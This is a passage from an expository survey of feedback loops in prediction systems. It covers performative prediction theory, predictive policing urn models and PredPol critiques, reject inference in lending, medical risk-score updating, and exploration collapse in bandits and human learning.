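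Both results concern the worst case. They rule out a general guarantee, but do not show that actual borrowers or drivers behave this way. If a model has only a few parameters, an organisation could also search a grid of parameter values, unless it needed extreme precision. The paper leaves open how hard it is to find stable points in standard strategic classification, where people change their features to get a better decision, and suggests that this may be easier. It does prove PPAD-hardness for a version in which the institution also influences the cost of changing features, for instance through audits.

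Finding the performative optimum is also hard. Finding the best classifier in strategic classification was already known to be NP-hard. The 2026 paper considers a classifier that labels each kind of applicant on a finite list "accept" or "reject" and is scored by its accuracy after people have responded. Even finding a local optimum, a classifier that no change to a single label can improve, is PLS-hard.

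Polynomial local search (PLS) covers problems that can be solved by making small improvements until none remains. The process must end because there are finitely many solutions and each step improves the score, but it may take exponentially many steps. The proof encodes one such problem, splitting a network into two parts so that moving any single node would not increase the total weight of the links between them. A bank that improves its rules one at a time may therefore have no quick way to reach even a local optimum.

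### What online learning can guarantee

The theorem that Farina and Perdomo published in February 2026, under which a no-regret learner's mixture of models becomes stable however people respond, takes the form of an inequality. Let θ₁, …, θ_T be the models that an organisation deploys over T rounds. Regret is the total loss of these models minus the total loss that the best single model would have had on the same data. The theorem states that

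average loss of the deployed models ≤ average loss of any fixed θ′ + Regret/T

where both averages use the data that the deployed models produced. The guarantee holds on average over the random draw of cases, and a version with high probability needs a further assumption about the loss.

The learner must choose each model by applying a fixed rule to past data, the loss must be bounded, and regret must grow more slowly than T no matter what data arrive. The last term then shrinks to zero. The table lists some learners that meet these conditions, where d is the number of parameters.

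| Learner | Loss | Excess loss shrinks like |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on all data so far | Strongly convex | log T / T |
| Gradient descent with shrinking steps | Convex | 1/√T |
| Gradient descent with faster-shrinking steps | Strongly convex | log T / T |
| Online Newton step, which also uses curvature | Squared or logistic loss | d·log T / T |

The proof is short because standard regret bounds already hold against an opponent who sees the model before choosing the data, and a population that reacts to the model is one such opponent. The remaining step is to replace the sampled cases with the whole distribution. The errors from this replacement average out because the learner fixes each model before drawing its cases.

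Retraining only on the latest round does not qualify. In the traffic example it has a loss of 1 every night, while a constant forecast of ½ would have had a loss of only ¼ on the same outcomes. If the app retrains on its whole history, its forecasts run 1, 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, approaching ½, and its loss approaches ¼. With the linear loss, gradient descent moves to 0, but even retraining on the whole history jumps between −1 and 1 forever, because that loss is not strongly convex.

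This is consistent with the hardness result, which concerns finding one stable model. The theorem gives a list of models that is stable only as a whole, and averaging their parameters need not give a stable model. In the traffic example the average approaches ½, but if the app always forecast ½, the road would be clear every night and the app would retrain to 0. Similarly, in game theory, players who use no-regret methods quickly reach a pattern of play in which none of them would have gained by sticking to one fixed strategy, even when a Nash equilibrium is hard to find.

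The guarantee also extends to several organisations that influence the same population. Farina and Perdomo recount that an earlier theorem required the sum of the squares of the organisations' εβ/γ values to be below 1. If each value is 0.5, that condition holds for at most three organisations. The new result has no such limit, provided every organisation uses a no-regret learner.

Farina and Perdomo suggest that their theorem helps explain why common algorithms prevent runaway feedback, but this is true only in a narrow sense. In the bank-failure example, gradient descent still raises a forecast of 55 per cent to 85 per cent, and the resulting mixture passes the stability test. The test compares models on data that the deployed models have already shaped, so it does not count the failures that a lower forecast would have prevented.

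They also note that a stable solution can have the highest performative risk of any model. The borrower example shows this when the two groups start out identical (μ = 0) and ε is 0.7. Retraining settles at θ = 0, where the bank predicts even odds for everyone and the risk is 0.25. Every other model has a lower risk, down to 0.15 at θ = ½, because treating the groups differently makes their outcomes differ, which makes them easier to predict.

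### Populations with a memory

So far the population has responded only to the current model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the next distribution depend on the previous one as well:

P(next) = Tr(P; θ)

Here P is the current distribution of data, θ is the model just deployed, and Tr, the transition map, is a fixed rule that the organisation does not know. Their sensitivity condition limits both influences:

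W₁(Tr(P; θ), Tr(P′; θ′)) ≤ ε·W₁(P, P′) + ε‖θ − θ′‖

If ε is below 1 and the organisation keeps one model in place, the population eventually settles on a distribution that depends only on that model. Equilibrium now requires a stable pair of a model and a distribution, where the population settles on that distribution under the model and the model is the best fit to it.

Brown and colleagues prove that retraining every round converges to a unique stable pair if

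ε(1 + β/γ) < 1

With squared loss, where β = γ, this means that ε must be below ½, compared with 1 when the population has no memory. A linear example shows why memory matters:

y(next) = a + m·y + b·θ

Here y is the average outcome, m is the share of any change in y that persists into the next round, and b is the response to the new model. Under squared loss, retraining sets θ equal to the latest y, so past outcomes affect the next round both directly and through the model, and the loop gain is m + b. Brown and colleagues use the case m = b = ε, where the gain is 2ε and retraining diverges once ε exceeds ½.

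The estimate of about 0.17 for the gain in lending left out memory. If half of any rise in defaults persisted into the next round through damaged credit records, the gain would be about 0.67, and a standing error in the bank's records would grow by half instead of a fifth.

A slow response can sometimes make a loop more stable. In another setting that Brown and colleagues describe, a share s of the data reflects the new model each round and the rest stays as it was. A gain that would be b₀ with an immediate response becomes 1 − s(1 − b₀). This is the same formula as for a learner that takes small steps, so a slow response can also stop growing swings. Any loop with b₀ between −1 and 1 still settles, though it takes longer if b₀ is positive. Brown and colleagues' general condition does not cover this case when s is below ½, so it is sufficient for convergence but not always necessary.

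The condition is also hard to apply. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation has no clear way to check whether a fixed transition map exists, let alone measure its sensitivity. They recommend reading their guarantees as conditional statements.

Farina and Perdomo prove a version of their theorem for stateful populations that makes no assumption about memory. A no-regret learner does almost as well, on average over time, as the best fixed model would have done on the same sequence of data.

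### Waiting before retraining

An organisation can also wait for the population to settle before it retrains, which Brown and colleagues call delayed repeated risk minimisation. Waiting removes the effect of memory from each training set but takes longer overall. Their bound on the number of rounds needed to get within a distance δ of the stable pair grows like log²(1/δ) for delayed retraining, compared with log(1/δ) for retraining every round.

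In the linear example with ε = 0.4, retraining every round has a gain of 0.8 and cuts an error a thousandfold in 31 rounds. If the bank waits for the population to settle before each retraining, the gain per retraining is ε/(1 − ε), or 0.67, and the same reduction takes 18 retrainings. But the population needs about eight rounds to come within a thousandth of its settled state, so the whole process takes roughly 144 rounds. Waiting therefore requires fewer retrainings but more time. It does not stabilize a loop that is too strong, because ε/(1 − ε) also reaches 1 at ε = ½.

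Brown and colleagues also study a population of k equal groups that learn about new models at different speeds. The first group responds to the current model, the second to the previous one, and so on. The original condition, εβ/γ < 1, is enough for convergence here, whether the learner retrains every round or waits k rounds for all groups to catch up.

They simulated three such groups with the credit data that Perdomo and colleagues had used. All groups began with identical people, so any difference between them came from how fast they responded. With retraining every third round, the models took more rounds to converge at every response strength tested, but needed fewer training runs at the two weaker ones. At those strengths, accuracy was also high well before the models stopped changing, so a lender might not need full convergence.

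Waiting was not much fairer to the slower groups, although the researchers had expected it to be. Over the first ten rounds at the middle response strength, the fastest group received 2.37 per cent more low-risk predictions than the slowest when the bank retrained every round, and 2.09 per cent more when it waited. The gap then disappeared as the loop settled.

### Which users remain

A model can also change its population by driving some people away. Saig and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, treat this as a form of natural selection. The population consists of fixed groups whose shares change over time. Groups that receive more accurate predictions grow, as satisfied users stay and invite their friends, and groups that receive less accurate ones shrink.

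If the company trains its model once and never updates it, only the group for which the model is most accurate remains in the long run. Overall accuracy rises because the people the model serves badly leave, even though the model has not improved.

Saig and Rosenfeld prove that retraining does not protect the other groups if the company always deploys the most accurate classifier available for the current population. Under this policy, only one group survives in any stable outcome, and which one survives can depend on the starting mix. Several groups can coexist in balance, but any small disturbance destroys that balance.

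For example, a company might have to choose between two classifiers. One is right for 90 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B, and the other reverses these figures. If A makes up 55 per cent of users, the first classifier has the higher overall accuracy. If each group's next share is proportional to its current share multiplied by its accuracy, A's share rises from 55 to 65, 73 and 80 per cent in three rounds, and the first classifier's lead in overall accuracy widens each time. If A had started at 45 per cent, the company would have chosen the second classifier, and B's share would have grown in the same way.

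The general proof uses the fact that, for any fixed classifier, overall accuracy is a linear function of the groups' shares. The best available accuracy at each mix is the highest of these lines, so it forms a convex curve. Selection moves the population uphill on this curve, and the peaks are at the ends, where only one group remains.

Ordinary learning methods do not always find the most accurate classifier, and this can let groups coexist. Saig and Rosenfeld construct cases in which two groups have opposite biases that cancel out when the model trains on both. As one group grows, it loses more accuracy from the other's decline than it gains from its own larger share, so the mixture is stable.

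They also tested the idea on image datasets with simulated populations. In one test, group A was ordinary photographs and group B was their mirror images. A neural network was 93.5 per cent accurate on an equal mixture of the two, but only 92.6 per cent accurate when a single group remained. The equal mixture was unstable, so selection led to the less accurate outcome. In another test, with handwritten digits and deliberately noisy labels, the network memorised much of the noise. This produced a stable mixture on which accuracy was 80.4 per cent, below the ceiling of 84 per cent.

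A company that understands the process can keep a mixture stable by giving more weight to the shrinking group. If the target is an even split and group A has grown to 60 per cent, the company trains as if A made up only 40 per cent. Group B then receives the more accurate predictions and recovers. In the simulation with mirror images, this method kept both groups in the population at the higher accuracy.

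These results describe long-run tendencies and give no timescale. They also assume that groups do not overlap and that only accuracy affects their growth, but real users may stay with a poor service because they have no alternative.

If the model is roughly right, it complicates fairness audits. At any equilibrium, all surviving groups receive equally accurate predictions, since otherwise their shares would still be changing. An auditor who compares accuracy across current users could find no disparity because the groups the system served badly have already left.

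## Learning only from the cases the system chose to look at

Records can also be misleading when nobody has left or changed their behaviour, because the model determines where people look and therefore what they record. Policing is the best-studied example.

### Drug crime in Oakland

PredPol, an American company that sold crime forecasts to police departments, published an algorithm based on models of earthquakes. It divides a city into a grid and forecasts each square's crime rate as

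μ + the sum, over past crimes in the square, of kω·e^(−ω × days since the crime)

Here μ is the square's background rate, k is the number of further crimes expected to follow each recorded one, and ω sets how quickly this effect fades. Police then send extra patrols to the squares with the highest forecasts.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran this algorithm on police records from Oakland, California. To measure crime independently of the police, they built a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics and estimated its drug use from a national health survey. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but in 2010 police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

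For every day of 2011, Lum and Isaac recorded which squares the algorithm would have flagged. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the survey showed similar drug use in both groups. This disparity arose without a feedback loop, because the algorithm carried forward an imbalance in the records. In a separate simulation of feedback, they added 20 per cent to the crimes observed in each targeted square and included the extra crimes in later forecasts. The algorithm then predicted a growing share of crime in the squares it was already targeting. Lum and Isaac concluded that such software is "predicting future policing, not future crime".

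The 20 per cent was an assumption, and as The Markup (2021) points out, the study did not use predictions from any police department. PredPol replied, in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it does not forecast drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a reasonable objection to the size of the effect, since few people report drug use to the police and the records therefore depend heavily on where officers patrol. But selective enforcement, the company's reason for leaving out drug crimes, is the same mechanism that Lum and Isaac describe.

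### Two areas and an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduce the problem to one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds balls of two colours, one colour for each area, and each ball stands for a recorded crime. Every day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random.
2. Send the officer to the area of that colour.
3. Return the ball, and add another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime.

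The model is generous to the police, since it assumes that the officer finds crime at the true local rate and records it accurately.

If both areas have the same crime rate, this is the urn that Pólya and Eggenberger described in 1923, except that the urn doesn't change on days when the officer finds nothing. Area A's share of the patrols always settles, but on a random value. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With larger starting numbers, the final share varies less.

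| Starting balls of each colour | Standard deviation of the final share | Chance that one area ends with over three quarters of patrols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.04 | practically none |

The earliest records matter most. With one ball of each colour, the first crime found moves A's share from 50 per cent to either 67 or 33. With 100 of each, it moves the share by a quarter of a percentage point. Later data cannot show that an early imbalance arose by chance, because if A receives 80 per cent of the patrols, about 80 per cent of the recorded crime will be in A, as the model predicts.

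Ensign and colleagues also prove that if the officer finds crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B, B's share of patrols tends to 100 per cent. With rates this close, however, the shift is very slow. On the average path, the number of records in B grows like the number in A raised to the power 1.1. If A and B start with ten balls each, B reaches two thirds of the patrols after about 30,000 recorded crimes, and 90 per cent after about 350 billion. In practice, chance in the early records would affect the split of patrols far more than this long-run trend.

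A larger difference in crime rates speeds up the process, as does a shorter memory. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crime, using estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. The urn started with the historical counts of 609 and 379, and each ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000 days the first area's share of patrols approached 100 per cent, although it had only 57 per cent of the crime. They report similar results when no balls disappear, but in that case the first area's average share reaches only about 70 per cent in the same time.

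### Where an urn can settle

A general rule for urns appears in Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski (1987), *Non-Linear Urn Processes*. Let x be one area's share of the balls, and let q(x) be the chance that the next ball added belongs to that area. If the urn holds n balls, the expected change in the share when the next one arrives is

(q(x) − x)/(n + 1)

On a graph of q(x) against x, the share tends to rise where the curve lies above the diagonal and fall where it lies below. The share can therefore settle where the curve crosses the diagonal from above, but it moves away from points where the curve crosses from below. As Franchini (2025) recounts in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, several groups discovered this kind of urn independently in the early 1980s, and it has since been used to model markets in which buyers copy one another.

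In the policing urn with rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the curve for area B is

q(x) = 0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

This curve lies above the diagonal everywhere between 0 and 1, so B's share drifts up to 1. If the rates are equal, the curve is the diagonal, so the share doesn't drift and stays wherever early luck put it.

The slope of the curve is closely related to loop gain. If a police department retrained only on its latest large batch of records, the next share would be q(x), and the slope at a crossing would be the loop gain. The urn keeps all its records, so each new ball moves the share only 1/(n + 1) of the way towards q(x), on average. A small error is multiplied by

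1 − (1 − slope)/(n + 1)

This is the earlier formula for learning in small steps, except that the steps keep shrinking. Errors fade if the slope is below 1, are permanent if it is exactly 1 (as in Pólya's urn), and grow if it is above 1. A slope below −1 would make full retraining swing more and more widely, but an urn with that slope still settles because its steps shrink.

The urn sends patrols in proportion to recorded crime, whereas PredPol's forecasts direct them to the top-ranked squares. This makes the curve steeper. Arthur and colleagues analyse a chemical reaction whose rule would work for patrols too: draw three records at random and go to the area that has at least two of them. With equal crime rates, this gives

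q(x) = 3x² − 2x³

The curve is S-shaped and crosses the diagonal at ½ with a slope of 1.5, so an even split is unstable and one area eventually receives nearly all the patrols. On the average path, an area that starts with 11 of 20 records has 90 per cent of all records after about 3,500 recorded crimes. This concentration of patrols is much more dangerous than a small difference in crime rates.

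### Crimes that residents report

Police records also include crimes that residents report. Ensign and colleagues assume these reports do not depend on where officers patrol, which makes them anchor data. If the areas have equal crime rates and the department gives reports and patrol discoveries equal weight, the curve becomes q(x) = (1 + x)/3. It crosses the diagonal from above at ½, with a slope of ⅓, so patrols settle on an even split whatever happens early on.

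Reports do not remove the distortion when crime rates differ. In the Oakland example, the formula gives the first area 60 per cent of patrols, though it has 57 per cent of the crime. When that area is paired with a randomly chosen one instead, it gets 66 per cent of patrols for 61 per cent of the crime. These errors of three and five points are far smaller than the error from sending every patrol to one area.

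This improvement depends on residents reporting crime at the same rate everywhere. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated crime in Bogotá using survey data on how often victims in each district go to the police. Predicted hot spots moved from districts with high crime and low reporting to districts where people reported more, including some with only medium crime. The simulation did not include patrols, so the error came entirely from the reports.

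Patrol discoveries do not correct such an error in the urn model. Suppose two areas have equal crime, but residents report 60 per cent of crimes in A and 30 per cent in B. The department again gives reports and discoveries equal weight, and officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go. The urn settles with two thirds of the patrols in A, which is A's share of the reports. Each area's share of discoveries matches its share of patrols, so the discoveries add no independent evidence about where crime occurs.

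Finding areas with low reporting is difficult. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas, but warns that an unusual profile does not show how much crime goes unreported.

### Weighting by the chance of a visit

Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding some of the crimes that patrols find. After each discovery, the department draws a second ball and records the crime only if its colour differs from that of the ball used to choose where to patrol. If A receives 90 per cent of the patrols, the department keeps, on average, 10 per cent of the crimes found in A and 90 per cent of those found in B. If one visit in ten finds a crime in either area, 100 visits would find nine crimes in A and one in B, and the department would record an average of 0.9 from each.

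The chance that the next recorded crime comes from A is then A's crime rate divided by the sum of the two rates, whatever A's current share of patrols, so the curve is flat and the loop gain is zero. Instead of discarding crimes, the department could keep them all and divide each by the probability of having visited that area. This is Horvitz–Thompson weighting, a survey statistics method published in 1952. In the example with unequal reporting, it would lower A's share from 67 to about 55 per cent, because the discoveries would count as independent evidence.

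The researchers also applied their filter to PredPol's inputs, leaving the algorithm unchanged. They simulated a year of patrols 300 times for each pair of Oakland areas. Without the filter, the forecasts varied widely between runs and did not settle on the true ratio of crime rates. With the filter, they were still noisy but fluctuated around that ratio.

To use this correction, a department has to know the probability of each visit, and that probability can never be zero. If officers go only to the top-ranked squares, they make no discoveries elsewhere that could be given extra weight, so the department would have to send some patrols to low-ranked squares at random. Very small probabilities also cause trouble, since a crime found in a square with a 1 per cent chance of a visit counts a hundred times.

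The correction also assumes that a visit uncovers the same fraction of crime in each area. If officers are more vigilant or stop more people in a predicted hot spot, the weights do not remove the resulting bias. Another option is to predict offences that enter the records whether or not police are nearby. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, chose its target offences partly for this reason.

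### Baltimore, Los Angeles and newer systems

Police also chose hot spots from past records before they had predictive software. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared PredPol's algorithm with two simpler hot-spot methods, which map the density of crime over the past month or a longer history. They simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore using real crime records. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a given crime there. The eight scenarios varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports entered the data.

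PredPol's algorithm detected the most crime on average in seven of the eight scenarios, and it usually spread patrols more fairly between Black and white neighbourhoods. But patrols became more unequal between individual neighbourhoods over time in all eight scenarios with PredPol, in six with the one-month method and in three with the long-history method. This fits the urn model, in which a longer memory slows the loop. An algorithm that does well in a simulation of less than a year could therefore do worse later.

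Patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol's algorithm used only aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios when it used all crimes. Semsar and colleagues treated the recorded crimes as all the crime that had occurred and gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate. Their results therefore include only the bias that the loop adds, not any bias already in the police records.

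PredPol's founders ran a randomised trial in Los Angeles in which the algorithm chose the hot spots on some days and human analysts chose them on others. They found no significant difference between the two in the racial make-up of arrests. Semsar and colleagues object that the trial did not examine where patrols became concentrated after long use. It also compared the algorithm with analysts who may have relied on equally biased records, so it gives little evidence of whether either method matched the true pattern of crime.

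More recent systems select individuals as well as places. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a US Border Patrol programme that searches licence-plate data for "suspicious" driving patterns and flags vehicles for officers to stop. A stop shows whether a flagged driver was breaking the law, but nobody learns this about the drivers the system did not flag. Retraining the system on the results of these stops could teach it to flag fewer innocent drivers, but not to find the offenders it was missing.

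*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists feedback loops among the risks of hot-spot prediction and cites a knife crime model from Britain's West Midlands Police as a deployed example. Semsar and colleagues note that few studies have followed such biases over time in real deployments. The evidence for runaway policing loops still comes mainly from simulations and mathematical models.

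### Loans that nobody made

Refusing loans can leave a large gap in a lender's records, because the lender doesn't learn whether the refused applicants would have repaid. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes 59,593 applications to Kreditech, a German lender. The company accepted 39,579 and refused 18,047. The remaining 1,967 applicants received loans without being scored, so they included people the model would normally have refused.

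The policing urn goes wrong because it counts crimes without dividing by the number of visits. A bank avoids that mistake by calculating defaults as a share of loans, but it has no repayment data on the people it refuses, so its lasting errors tend to be overestimates of risk. Lending to a group whose risk it has underestimated produces defaults that reveal the mistake, but the bank may never find out that it has overestimated the risk of a group it refuses.

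A test on accepted applicants also overstates the model's accuracy, because it leaves out the applicants the model rated riskiest (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024, *Fighting Sampling Bias*). Loans granted at random, like those in the Kreditech data, give a fairer test.

The bank can give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones, but this works only if it accepted some applicants of each kind and based its decisions only on information in the data. The second condition fails if, for example, loan officers turned people down because of court judgments that the data do not include. The accepted applicants would then be safer than refused applicants who looked the same in the data.

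Lenders also try to guess whether refused applicants would have repaid and add those guesses to the training data. Kozodoi and colleagues tested this approach on randomly approved loans and found only modest potential. Correcting the estimate of the model's accuracy was more useful. Using the corrected estimate to decide what share of applicants to accept raised profit by about 8 per cent.

### Risk scores that prevent what they predict

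In medicine, the data often don't show what would have happened without treatment. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, give the example of a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. The score correctly identifies a drug as dangerous, so doctors take patients off it, and fewer of those patients need emergency care. Analysts then fit a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and later admissions. The drug now looks safer than it is, and if the new score replaces the old one, doctors may leave future patients on the drug.

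Liley and colleagues assume that a higher score always leads to more intervention and that more intervention lowers the risk, so the loop is self-negating and has a single stable score. If the loop gain at that score is −1 or below, repeated updating ends up alternating between two scores, unless the first score equals the stable one. If the response is weak enough at every score, the scores converge.

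Suppose a group of patients has a 60 per cent risk without treatment, and each point on the score leads to enough care to lower that risk by half a point. The first four scores are 60, 30, 45 and 37.5 per cent, and later scores settle at 40. If each point instead lowers the risk by a full point, the scores alternate between 60 and 0.

Even the stable score can mislead a doctor who uses it to allocate treatment. It correctly predicts that 40 per cent of these patients will have the outcome under their current care. But another group, with an untreated risk of 40 per cent that no available care can reduce, would also score 40, so the doctor could not tell from the scores which group benefits from treatment.

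Better statistical methods do not necessarily solve the problem. Liley and colleagues construct an example in which the method for fitting the score improves but the score's measured accuracy in use gets worse. A hospital might then reject a better score because it appeared less accurate. The researchers suggest modelling the effects of treatment explicitly, choosing interventions directly instead of letting them follow from the score, or withholding the score for a random group of patients. The last option gives an unbiased estimate of risk, but the patients in that group lose any benefit from the score.

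Other medical predictions are self-fulfilling. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that predict whether a patient will die. A high predicted risk can lead doctors to replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, after which the patient dies. The death is then recorded as a correct prediction, even if treatment would have saved the patient.

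## How exploration collapses

A learner that always picks the option that looks best can give up on a good option too early. Its exploration has then collapsed, and it no longer gets the data that could raise its estimate of that option. A bank that never lends to applicants it considers risky has the same problem.

### A better option, usually abandoned

Suppose a learner chooses repeatedly between two options. The safe option always pays 0.5, and the learner knows this. The risky option pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. It is therefore worth 0.6 on average, but the learner has to estimate that value from experience:

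estimate = (successes + 1)/(trials + 2)

The estimate starts at 0.5. The learner keeps trying the risky option until the estimate falls below 0.5, which happens as soon as failures outnumber successes. It then switches to the safe option.

Let h be the chance that failures ever get one ahead. The first trial fails with probability 0.4, which puts them ahead at once. If it succeeds, failures must first draw level and then gain one more, and each of these steps has probability h. Hence

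h = 0.4 + 0.6h²

The solutions are h = 1 and h = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. Successes are more common than failures, so some learners never see failures get ahead. This rules out h = 1, so h is 2/3.

Two learners in three therefore abandon the better option for good. Most do so early. Forty per cent of all learners quit after a single failure, with an estimate of 0.33, and 54 per cent have quit by the fifth trial. Over 1,000 rounds, the average learner earns about 66 units less than it would by always choosing the risky option. A learner that has quit receives 0.5 in every round, as it expected, so its records show no sign of a mistake and its belief is a stable point.

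### What random trials cost

The usual fix is for the learner to pick whichever option currently looks worse in a fixed share of rounds, chosen at random. Averaged over all learners, it takes ten trials of the risky option while it looks worse before its estimate stays at or above 0.5 for good. If the share is 5 per cent, those ten trials are spread over 200 rounds. The learner takes the safe option in the other 190, giving up 0.1 of expected reward each time. After that, it still wastes 5 per cent of its rounds on the safe option.

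| Share of rounds spent on the option that looks worse | Average loss before the estimate recovers for good | Loss per 1,000 rounds after that |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1 |
| 5% | 19 | 5 |
| 20% | 4 | 20 |

With 5 per cent experimentation, the learner loses at most 24 units in total over the first 1,000 rounds, compared with 66 if it never experiments. The best constant share of experimentation is about 10 per cent for a run of 1,000 rounds and 1 per cent for 100,000.

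A learner can do better by experimenting less as it learns more. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, trace the idea to Herbert Robbins, who in 1952 pointed out that greedy choice can get stuck and proposed experiments on a fixed schedule. In 1985 Lai and Robbins replaced the schedule with upper confidence bounds. The learner adds a margin to each option's estimate, gives options it has tried less a larger margin, and picks the option with the highest total. A neglected option's margin slowly grows, so the learner eventually returns to it.

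### Why pessimism outlasts optimism

If the risky option is worse than it looks, further trials correct the error. If it succeeds only 40 per cent of the time, failures are certain to outnumber successes eventually. This takes five trials on average, for a total loss of half a unit. Underestimating a good option, by contrast, leads to a loss of a tenth of a unit in every round.

When the two options are equally good, the learner still ends up with the safe one. If the risky option succeeds half the time, its failures are again certain to outnumber its successes at some point, and three quarters of learners drop it within ten trials. An observer might conclude that they dislike risk, although they care only about the average payoff.

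In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) offered a theoretical explanation of why people and organisations seem to avoid risk and resist change. They argued that repeating whatever has succeeded is enough to produce this pattern, even in a learner with no aversion to risk. They called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, nor on a cold one.

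Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias remains even when learners sample a disliked option less often without dropping it. Suppose an option yields 1 or 0 with equal probability, and a learner tries it nine more times after a good first result but only once more after a bad one. The learner's expected average is 0.55 after a good first result and 0.25 after a bad one. Across many learners the mean is 0.4, though the true value is 0.5, because a bad first result is averaged with fewer later ones.

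The problem remains even when the learner uses probability correctly. If all success rates from 0 to 1 are equally common among risky options, the formula in the example gives the same estimate as Bayes' rule. A greedy learner that uses it still abandons 39 per cent of the risky options that are better than the safe one. Denrell proves more generally that most Bayesian learners underestimate the risky option.

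### Learning traps in people

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, tested the asymmetry with a computer game about eating beans. The beans varied in shape and number of speckles, with ten levels of each. Players gained 10 points for eating a good bean and lost 10 for eating a bad one. They learned a bean's value only if they ate it.

When the researchers later asked players to classify the beans, they recognised bad ones more accurately than good ones. Players who mistook a bad bean for a good one ate it and discovered the mistake, but those who mistook a good bean for a bad one avoided it and kept the false belief. Players also tended to classify beans they had never seen as bad. The difference in accuracy disappeared when the game showed every bean's value, whether or not the player ate it. Gains and losses were also the same size, so the fact that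 players saw only the values of beans they ate explains the difference better than a general tendency to remember harm.

A more persistent trap arises when people ignore some of what they see. In *The Limits of Learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) had participants decide whether to approach or avoid cartoon bees. The bees had several two-valued features, and a combination of two features marked the dangerous ones. Suppose the dangerous bees are the quarter with both stripes and double wings. A person who thinks all striped bees are dangerous will avoid half of all bees, including every dangerous one. This person is never stung, but also doesn't approach the harmless striped bees that would disprove the rule.

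Many participants settled on a one-feature rule like this. Several changes to the task should have helped, according to computer simulations, but people kept falling into the trap. Testing the rule is also unpleasant because half the striped bees are dangerous.

Denrell has used the same mechanism to reinterpret discrimination and in-group bias. Someone who avoids a group after one bad encounter, for example, loses the chance of better ones. The games were short and used artificial stimuli. They make this account plausible, but they do not show how much real prejudice arises this way.

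### Incomplete learning

A learner that plans ahead can still fall into these traps. Michael Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974) considers a shop that chooses from a finite set of prices without knowing how demand depends on price. Even if the shop weighs the value of information perfectly, it may settle on the wrong price forever, because it discounts the future. If each round counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, all future rounds together are worth only nine present ones. A test that might reveal a gain of 0.1 per round is then worth at most 0.9, so a shop that thinks the gain unlikely will rationally skip the test.

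Most firms do not plan even this far ahead. According to Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, companies commonly estimate demand from past sales and then charge whatever price looks most profitable. The authors had lenders in mind, among others, since auto loans and credit cards are often priced customer by customer. In their main example, the chance of a sale at price p follows one of two lines:

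steep demand: 1.4 − 0.9p

flat demand: 0.8 − 0.3p

The most profitable price is 0.78 if demand is steep and 1.33 if it is flat. The two demand lines cross at a price of 1, where both give a 50 per cent chance of a sale, so a seller who charges 1 cannot learn from its sales which line is correct.

The seller starts by treating the two demand lines as equally likely. After each customer, it updates the odds and charges the price with the highest expected profit. Once it gives flat demand a probability of two thirds, that price is exactly 1, and learning stops. Harrison and colleagues prove that the seller's belief can approach this value but never cross it. If demand is flat, the belief always converges to two thirds, and if demand is steep, this happens half the time. From then on, the seller loses 6 per cent of its possible profit on every customer when demand is flat and 8 per cent when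 it is steep. In simulations, the average total loss over 500 customers equalled the ideal profit from about 27 customers.

A small amount of experimentation nearly eliminates this loss. The seller charged a test price of 0.5 whenever its belief came within 0.3 of the sticking point, and its total loss over 2,000 customers equaled the profit from about four. But the experiments have to be informative. With a test price of 1, where the lines cross, the loss was 144.

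Greedy pricing works well in another of their examples, where demand follows one of two S-shaped curves. As the seller becomes more confident in the second curve, the most profitable price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12. This jump skips the uninformative price of 0.95, so the seller quickly identifies the right curve.

Keskin and Zeevi studied a wider class of decisions, such as a doctor choosing a drug dose while still learning its effect. The decision maker fits an unknown parameter to all past results and then acts as if the estimate were certain. Keskin and Zeevi proved that the estimates can converge to a wrong value at which the decisions reveal nothing more about the parameter. Small random changes to the decisions prevent this. Without them, random fluctuations in the true parameter are not enough, and the estimates move off the wrong value only if the parameter drifts away from it fast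 enough.

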